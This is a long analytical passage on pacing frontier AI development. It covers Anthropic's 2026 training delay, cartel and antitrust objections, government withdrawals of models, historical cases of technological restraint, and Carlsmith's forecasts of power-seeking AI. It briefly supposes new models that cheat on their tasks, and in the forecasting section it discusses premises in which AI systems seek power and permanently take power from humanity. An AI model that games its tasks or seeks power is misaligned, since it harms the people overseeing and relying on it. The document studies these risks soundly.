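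OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be relaxed as safeguards improve. Developers would first have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is a plausible common scale because it takes little compute to calculate and falls steadily as models improve, but the proposal does not set a numerical limit or a date, or name an enforcer. OpenAI argued for common standards partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

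### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News. Scripps News puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the gain was roughly $200 billion. If investors had regarded the delay as a serious loss of future revenue, the price would probably have fallen.

The rise is weak evidence about restraint, though. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26, when its filing for the share sale listed as a risk its decision to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Investors who had read the filing learned nothing new about the delay on November 30. Tech Trenches also notes that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The shares had been up by only about 7% in the morning. They had also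 fallen far since the first day of trading, when the company was worth $2 trillion, and shares that have fallen sharply often rebound.

Some of the news, including the pause on releases and the 14-day wait, was new to investors. They could have punished Anthropic for its first safety delay as a public company, but they did not visibly do so.

### Whether the delays are long enough to matter

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese developer.

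The losses from a delay look much smaller to someone who worries about catastrophe. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a six-week delay means going without that improvement for six weeks.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) makes this objection sharply in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after the second essay he changed the 50 to 85.

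Häggström's assumption that all progress stops during the wait is deliberately generous, since Anthropic can keep using the previous model. If research with that model runs at 80% of the speed it would reach with the new one, the wait sets progress back by only 2.8 days per generation.

| Length of wait | Time bought over six generations if research stops | If research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
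| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days |

Even the legally required wait that Amodei wants might delay frontier AI by only two to four months in total, unless the agency extended it. The wait would have more effect if new models sped up research so much that the old ones contributed little by comparison, which is also the situation people fear most.

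Besides causing delay, a two-week waiting period may give Anthropic enough time to find out that a new model cheats on its tasks before the model writes any code for its successor. The benefit depends on what Anthropic does about such a finding, which the 14-day rule does not specify.

Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that Scott Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended. The dispute is largely about whether a company that stopped would prompt its rivals or governments to act, or would only lose its influence.

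Amodei believes that companies respond to one another, and he gives hiring as a mechanism. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This economic incentive for safety comes from competition for scarce researchers rather than for customers, and it is plausible as long as a few hundred people are hard to replace. It would weaken if AI took over their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must stay near the front for this to work well, which makes everyone else hurry too. He thinks this is a poor trade-off if even the best current practice is inadequate.

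### Whether slowing down pays

Other critics think the companies would profit from the slowdown they recommend. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers favor companies that can afford many lawyers, since they can write the rules and then keep competitors out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests, resident evaluators and a three-month wait, while a small laboratory trying to reach the frontier would carry the same burden with far less money.

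Critics charge that pacing is a cartel, an agreement among sellers to compete less. The charge has some logic. Developers spend heavily on training because their rivals do. If all of them trained new models half as often, each could keep its customers and spend much less.

Some people are also suspicious of the timing. Delaying a training run from November to January moves some of its cost out of the quarter in which a company first sells shares, and may free computers to serve paying customers. Tech Trenches observes that nearly every warning from Anthropic in 2026 came within days of a product launch or a financing event, but admits that nobody can prove anyone planned this. Companies like Anthropic launch products so often that many of their announcements would fall near a launch by chance.

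The best support for this reading is a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October, six weeks before the second essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Two days after the draft bill became public, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change the wording, and Amodei's essay now says that states should be free to go further in most areas.

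Several facts weigh against the cartel charge. Cartels raise prices, yet OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra for a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra, and Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task. The proposed waiting period would also be an odd choice for a market leader, because it places the most restriction on the company whose new model is furthest ahead and leaves followers free to catch up with older ones. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes any weakening of liability, whereas a company that wanted only protection from competitors would probably ask for protection from lawsuits too. OpenAI also postponed its share sale, which would be an expensive step if its aim were to prepare for that sale.

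A company may have mixed motives for proposing a rule, and the rule can benefit both the company and the public. Some future events would still help distinguish between interpretations of the company's motives.

The earliest evidence will come in January, when the delayed training is due to start. If Anthropic extends the delay because its safety work is unfinished, while Google sells a stronger model, it will lose more than any publicity from the delay could be worth. If it starts on time whatever the state of the work, the delay was probably little more than a scheduling decision. Outsiders currently could not tell which had happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody will see the training start. The newsletter still believes that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

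The embedded evaluators could settle much of this by publishing the planned and actual dates of training runs, along with logs of which research used a new model during its first 14 days. Anthropic's accounts will also help. If the company is slowing down to save money, its total spending on computing should fall below plan. If it is doing so for safety, the spending should move to safety work or stay at the same level while training is delayed.

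A company's response to legislation is another test of whether it wants safety or a cartel, because companies can support a strong law in an essay and a weak one in private. A company that wants safety should support rules that bind it more tightly than its smaller competitors, even when they cost it money, while one that wants a cartel should lose interest once a bill exempts newcomers and keeps liability in place.

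### Why rivals cannot simply agree

If the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train no stronger model until July, they might well be breaking the law. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a good cause is a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts have reason to be strict, because almost any cartel can claim some public benefit.

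Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. They were mostly talking about different things. A company can hire an independent auditor, write a safety case or delay its own model on its own authority, but it cannot safely agree with its competitors on when they will all stop, which theory suggests is what they need most.

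A statute would remove the difficulty, because companies that each obey a legal limit on the pace of development have not made an agreement with one another. Even a sincere developer therefore has a reason to ask for regulation, which is one reason such requests do not by themselves prove bad faith.

On September 29, the White House produced something weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with Brockman for OpenAI. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the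 companies may choose their own evaluators and tests. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. They could use these meetings to coordinate on pacing, although a president's signature on a voluntary pact presumably doesn't suspend competition law.

### Governments at the brake and the accelerator

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This was the year's most forceful interruption, although the government later dismissed the idea of slowing down. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days in which customers could not buy a working planner that many of them wanted.

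The government required Anthropic to fix a jailbreak before Fable could return. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, considered this impossible. A model that can write secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code, so a safeguard that stopped every disguised request for an attack would also stop much ordinary programming. A week into the withdrawal, he estimated a little under a 50% chance that it would end by July 1. Either Anthropic found a fix that satisfied officials, or the officials settled for less than they had asked for.

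The episode shows that a government can stop the sale of a frontier model within days without a new law, but not that it would keep one off the market for long. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request, so Anthropic's main rival could not simply step in. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice, though it is officially a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The administration has refused to publish the details, according to The Information, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has delayed a model or why.

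In September, Trump boasted of this power while condemning the calls to slow down. He wrote that his administration had stopped AI companies, and Amodei in particular, from doing bad things, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* reports that in another post he urged Americans not to kill the golden goose. The two positions can be reconciled, since a government that wants to win a race may stop a model it considers a security threat and still want the next one as soon as possible.

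The Commerce Department used export controls to take an American model off the market. Export controls also keep advanced chips out of China, which slows Chinese developers. Amodei supports three chip bills, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If chip controls work, they give American companies more time to be careful. But they also give China's government a reason to regard every American proposal for a joint slowdown as a trick.

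Congress could make efforts to slow frontier AI more predictable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that members had put forward by December 4, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

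Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's doubling time held for that long, agents could by then finish tasks 32 times as long as those they can finish today.

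## Valuable technologies that were delayed or abandoned

The attempts to slow AI in 2026 are too recent to show whether restraint can last. Older technologies offer a longer record, but people disagree about whether it shows that profitable technologies are inevitable or that societies reject them fairly often.

### The argument from simultaneous invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong form of technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay they wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor.

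Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Isolated civilisations also arrive at the same inventions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a technology appears soon after its prerequisites do, and that AI agents able to replace workers entirely will appear because they are so much more useful than tools.

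Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But simultaneous invention doesn't show how well a ban on smelting would have worked, because nobody was trying to stop either man, and a ban enforced by both their countries would have affected them both.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago adds that some societies ignored useful inventions. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Drago argues that a lack of suitable animals does not fully explain this, because people can push carts themselves. Drago also calls the essay's position unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a missing technology will arrive later or was not important enough. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility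 that humanity will get better at acting together.

Barnett and colleagues concede that societies can delay and regulate technologies. They set nuclear power aside because coal, gas and hydroelectric power can replace it, and human cloning because any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear. Their narrower claim is that nobody can forgo a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage, and their best example is nuclear weapons.

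### Temptations that people resisted

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives can work slowly even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any economic pressure as infinitely strong, and so dismiss every measure that would only slow AI development.

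The research group AI Impacts has collected such cases more systematically. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

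Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

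The covid case is a problem for the narrower claim, because the benefit would have been immediate and very large. But AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months sooner, because demand was not changing that quickly. Similarly, no company can charge the world for the cooling that geoengineering would provide. These cases show that societies forgo enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence that companies forgo enormous profits, as AI developers would have to do.

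AI Impacts also explains why regulators can resist such large financial incentives. Officials are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely held to account for refusing something useful.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. On July 26, 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop until they had assessed the hazards. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976.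 The rules matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The highest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

Restraint became harder once there was money to make. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory kept working with the results for about a month after discovering the breach, and only later destroyed them. An observer in one laboratory there reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

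Genentech, a new company, won the race to make insulin in bacteria by legally avoiding the NIH's rules. The rules covered natural DNA from animals, which might carry hidden viruses, so Genentech had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. By September 1978 its bacteria were making insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly had signed a contract with it. The NIH began relaxing its rules a few months later, as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

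The moratorium lasted seven months and probably cost little, because nobody had a product to sell yet. But the later rules changed what companies did by making a safer method the quickest way to a valuable drug, which most safety rules don't achieve.

Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, so they did not have to follow the NIH rules. Local governments partly filled the gap. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 and then wrote its own regulations. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that biotechnology companies came to prefer towns with such rules, because firms that complied had less reason to fear that angry residents would shut them down. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

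### Nuclear power and who loses the money

AI Impacts notes that many countries have blocked or slowed the construction of nuclear plants, in some cases at a cost of billions of dollars a year. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries that had built 58% of the world's reactors. Construction costs fell quickly until the late 1960s and then rose. Lang calculates that if the early progress had continued, nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015. That progress might have stalled anyway, so the true loss may be much smaller. But it is plausible that regulation and public opposition kept costs from falling, because companies built fewer plants and had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

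There is a firmer estimate for Germany, which shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the paper estimated about $12 billion. Power companies would not have earned anything for preventing those deaths, so the private profit lost was much smaller than the total cost.

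Italy had four reactors when a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, effectively ended its nuclear programme. It then became one of Europe's largest users of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants. A country that banned AI planners could come to rely on foreign ones even faster, because its companies could use them over the internet.

### Human clones and modified crops

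Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, but human reproductive cloning is still almost unknown. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic manipulation of humans, even without an explicit agreement. One researcher in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it. No race followed, which suggests that after one party breaks a norm of restraint, others can keep to it if they lose nothing by doing so.

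Cloning is probably not very profitable, though. People who want children usually have other options, and a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the results. Barnett and colleagues are right that thirty years of restraint on cloning is weak evidence that people would hold back a product that earns money in its first month.

Genetically modified crops are a better test, because farmers outside Europe have bought them for decades. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004 and has regulated them strictly since. European farmers could still plant ordinary seed, so the loss was any extra yield or pesticide savings from the modified crops, which is much less than the value of the harvest.

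On June 17, 2026, after nearly three decades of restraint, the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201 to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional once regulators verify them. More heavily modified plants will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide, the traits seed companies have sold most successfully elsewhere, will also need both. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

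### When competition beat caution

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it fitted new engines to its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane, called the 737 MAX, handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and did not mention the software in the pilots' manual. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 737 MAX as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus.

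Nobody doubted that Boeing would build a new version of its best-selling plane, so the case concerns how much safety a company gives up. It is also a reason not to rely on a company's long-term interests to keep its products safe. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, far more than a second sensor and better training would have. Boeing made both changes before the plane returned to service. Regulators had grounded it in the United States for 20 months, which shows that governments can stop a very profitable product after its dangers become obvious.

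### How AI planners compare

| Technology | Private profit | Capable producers | Visibility of harm | Checking compliance | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1978 | Small at first, then large | Dozens of laboratories | Low, since the feared harm did not occur | Fairly easy for work on public grants, hard for private firms | Yes, artificial genes |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, as much of the benefit is public | Few | High for accidents, low for the pollution they replace | Easy | Coal and gas at first, though coal was deadlier; later renewables |
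| Human cloning | Probably small and slow | Probably many | High if a child is born ill | Hard before a birth | Yes, other fertility treatment |
| Modified crops in Europe | Moderate | A few large seed companies | Low | Easy for added genes, hard for small edits | Yes, ordinary crops |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Very large | Two | Low until the crashes, then very high | Hard during design, easy once grounded | Yes, the same plane with a second sensor and more training |
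| AI planners in 2026 | Very large, though much of it still lies ahead | A handful at the frontier, more within a year | High for break-ins, low for rare catastrophes | Hard from outside | Tools, for some tasks |

AI planners differ from the restrained technologies mainly in how much private profit they offer. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were already taking in about $100 billion a year. Developers can charge for most of what a planner does, whereas a nuclear company cannot charge people for cleaner air. Of the five cases, only the 737 MAX offered one company comparable profit, and in that case precautions failed at first and were tightened after the crashes.

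Restraint is easier when there are few producers. Suppose that each capable producer has a 98% chance of holding back in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that three producers all hold back for ten years is then 0.98^30, or about 55%. With thirty producers, the chance is about 55% for one year and 0.2% for ten. Only a few companies can now build a frontier planner. People with the necessary skills are also scarce, and Drago notes that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta. But Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are only six to twelve months behind American ones, so the number of companies able to build a planner of any given strength rises quickly.

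The harm from AI has been only partly visible. The break-in at Hugging Face was public and alarming, but it killed nobody. AI Impacts finds that opponents of a technology cite its disasters for decades, so a worse accident could change opinion about AI more than any argument has. The public may also draw a different lesson from an accident than experts intend. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason to have no nuclear reactors at all, although it was a good argument for building better ones.

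Compliance is harder to check for AI than for nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that anyone can see a reactor being built, whereas a data centre training a planner looks much like one updating a search engine. Evaluators inside companies could help check compliance at developers that admit them. Once a model is free to download, the closest precedent for controlling it is probably encryption. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but Barnett and colleagues write that the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

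Tools can replace planners for some work, and the supply of substitutes depends partly on policy. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology in time to displace a more dangerous one. The 737 MAX suggests another kind of substitute, a safer version of the same product. For AI, that might be a planner with tighter permissions and better monitoring. Customers would give up much less by using it than by replacing planners with tools.

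Older technologies such as nuclear power are imperfect precedents for AI. Nuclear power stagnated because companies could not learn without building plants. An AI developer can use an unsold model for its own research and keep improving it, so a ban on sales would slow development much less. Nuclear regulation also tolerates some failures, because the danger grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactors. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, rules that worked as well as nuclear safety rules would not be good enough.

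Scientific taboos have also worked best early. The taboo on geoengineering research lasted until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Many thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Regulators may also face different incentives with AI. An official who blocks a vaccine trial rarely takes the blame for deaths the vaccine could have prevented, but an American official who blocked a frontier model in 2026 could expect critics to say that China was winning.

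### How long a delay has to last

While a society holds back a technology, nobody can tell whether it has abandoned the technology or only delayed its adoption. For decades Italy seemed to have abandoned nuclear power. But on September 23, 2026, its Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for new reactors, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law does not authorise any reactor, and construction is still years away. One reason for the change is that data centres are expected to need more electricity, so the growth of AI is contributing to Italy's return to nuclear power.

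Other countries are moving the same way. Switzerland banned new nuclear plants after a 2017 referendum. Its parliament backed lifting the ban in June 2026, but voters will make the final decision (Dönmez 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. The main exception is Germany, which closed its last three reactors in April 2023, according to the Czech news report *Konec „klimatického fundamentalismu“* (Aktuálně.cz).

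A determinist can count Italy as a success because the technology seems to be coming back, but the vote came 39 years after the referendum. If societies held back the most dangerous AI planning systems for that long, people who worry about AI would consider it a triumph. Once Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible, the practical disagreement is about how long it can last and whether anyone would use the time well. Scientists used a few years of delay on recombinant DNA to learn that their fears were exaggerated.

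Delay may also be harder to sustain for AI. Nuclear power became less attractive while countries held it back, because construction costs rose. AI planning systems would probably become cheaper to build each year during a pause, because chips and training methods would keep improving for other purposes, so the temptation to break a ban would grow.

### Choosing cases after the outcome is known

Both sides choose their evidence in a way that favours their conclusion. Barnett and colleagues count inventions that several people made at the same time, which leaves out any invention that everybody decided against. The AI Impacts project collects only cases of restraint, so neither method can show how often societies resist a tempting technology.

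The same problem affects explanations of restraint. Suppose a researcher finds that eight of ten technologies that societies held back had good substitutes. This would suggest that substitutes make restraint possible only if fewer than eight in ten of the technologies that went ahead also had them. Asilomar and the 737 MAX are famous because of how they turned out, so a pattern across a handful of such cases is only a reason to take a feature seriously.

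Hindsight also distorts estimates of value. People know what aluminium and the telephone were worth because they have used them for more than a century, whereas the trillions that geoengineering might have saved are a guess. People who regret that a technology was never built can overrate it, while those who think that anything valuable gets built can dismiss it as worthless.

A fairer test would follow every technology that worried people at some past date, such as 1975, to the present, including those now forgotten. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names eleven more candidates for study, among them airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Studying them would explain more about how restraint works but not how common it is, because the list includes only technologies that somebody seems to have held back from pursuing.

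## What forecasters, researchers and the public expect

Written forecasts avoid the problem of choosing cases after the outcome is known. Carlsmith made one in 2021 about the incentive to build AI planning systems, and more than thirty other people have since estimated the probability of the same premise.

### What the 80% refers to

Carlsmith splits the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He gives a 65% chance that APS systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, so his probability for both is 52%.

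People often misquote Carlsmith's 80% estimate. One critic described it online as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, but accepted a correction when others pointed to the text. The description was wrong because agentic AI includes ordinary booking agents, which are not APS systems, and because strong incentives require more than somebody trying. In the remaining 20% of cases, Carlsmith imagines that systems without both planning and strategic awareness are "basically the only game in town".

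The 20% comes mainly from the possibility that the combination isn't very useful and has little to do with safety, so the 80% is not an estimate of the chance that profit will outweigh caution. Safety concerns matter more to a later premise, that some APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gives this 65%, assuming the earlier premises hold. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects smaller accidents to make people more careful, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid damage on that scale. But he also expects the less responsible developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest.

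Carlsmith's appendix allows a rough estimate of how much he thinks incentives matter. One premise is that dangerous APS systems will be much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive to use. He gives it 40% if there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and 35% if that is left open. For both to be right, the figure without strong incentives, *x*, must satisfy

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × *x* = 35%

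which makes *x* 15%. Carlsmith rounded his numbers, so this is only approximate. It does fit his remark that people might build such systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity.

### What the reviewers thought

Carlsmith's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, collected reviews of the report from twelve people, eleven of whom gave a probability for the incentives premise. Their median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 90%.

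Thorstad, who gave the lowest figure, asked in his review for more clarity about what counts as planning and how much strategic awareness a system must have. These definitions strongly affect the estimate, because if strategic awareness requires a deep understanding of power, few commercial tasks will need it. One of the later forecasters gave separate answers for two definitions of strategic awareness. Thorstad's published criticism has since focused on a different step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that nobody has established a strong enough version of the claim that AI agents with very different goals would tend to seek power.

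Three reviewers gave 50%. One of them, who was anonymous, thought demand for machine learning might slow. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but sales figures since then are strong evidence against it.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel agreed with Carlsmith's 80% estimate but not with all his reasons. He argues in his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that planning is never strictly necessary, because a system with enough experience can learn any useful behaviour. A version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could match the real one if it played enough games. But for most real tasks, nobody can give a system that much experience or write an accurate simulation by hand. It is much more efficient to let the system build its own simulation and plan with it. Garfinkel therefore sees the available techniques as the main reason to expect planners.

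Carlsmith replied that some tasks do seem to require planning. His example is a system that lands on an unfamiliar planet and has to build a car from strange materials by a deadline. Most business tasks lie somewhere between playing Go and building that car. A company can test a web page on a million visitors, but it can't find the best location for a factory by trial and error.

Garfinkel also doubted that planning would emerge in systems that nobody had designed to plan. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that did dramatically better when they had more time to think. Developers have sold models like this since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but they trained these models to reason at length, so the models are better evidence that planning is useful than that it emerges without being designed.

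Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave the highest figure, 90%. Kokotajlo's main reason, which is close to Gwern's, is that some of the tasks people want to automate consist of gathering information, making a plan and carrying it out, so anything that does them is an agent by definition. He also thinks Carlsmith is too suspicious of intuitions about what a task requires, since many have proved right. For example, warehouse automation turned out to need robots that move around, although a clever sceptic might have predicted conveyor belts instead.

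### What the superforecasters thought

Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters separately estimated the probability of the incentives premise. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, with a median of 85%. They then discussed the questions, others joined them, and by May 2023 the median was 90%, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The discussion or the new participants may have contributed to the rise, but so may the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two dates.

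| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
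| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that companies would have strong reasons to build APS systems, and much less worried about the result. Two of the original 21 were certain of the incentives, yet one gave the trillion-dollar damage a 1% chance and the other 0.001%. So people can believe in the incentives without fearing AI or expecting a disaster.

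Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower total because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve. His doubt about their record applies equally to the 90% that supports his view.

### Multiplying cautious numbers

Carlsmith multiplies his six probabilities to get a total of 5%. Yudkowsky calls the danger in this method the "multiple stage fallacy". Forecasters are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100%, and the small reductions compound. If each of six steps really has a 95% chance, the chance of all six is 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80% gets 26%.

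Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine a world in which all the earlier premises are true. For instance, if developers have already released dangerous APS systems on a large scale, governments have probably been slow to react, which makes further failures more likely. A forecaster who pictures today's world at each step will miss this and estimate too low an overall probability. The conclusion may also come true even if one of the premises is false.

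There is some evidence of this effect. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability directly, the median was 1%. Part of that gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's product. That can't explain the gap in Garfinkel's estimates, which are all his own. They multiply to 0.4%, but he wrote in the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent.

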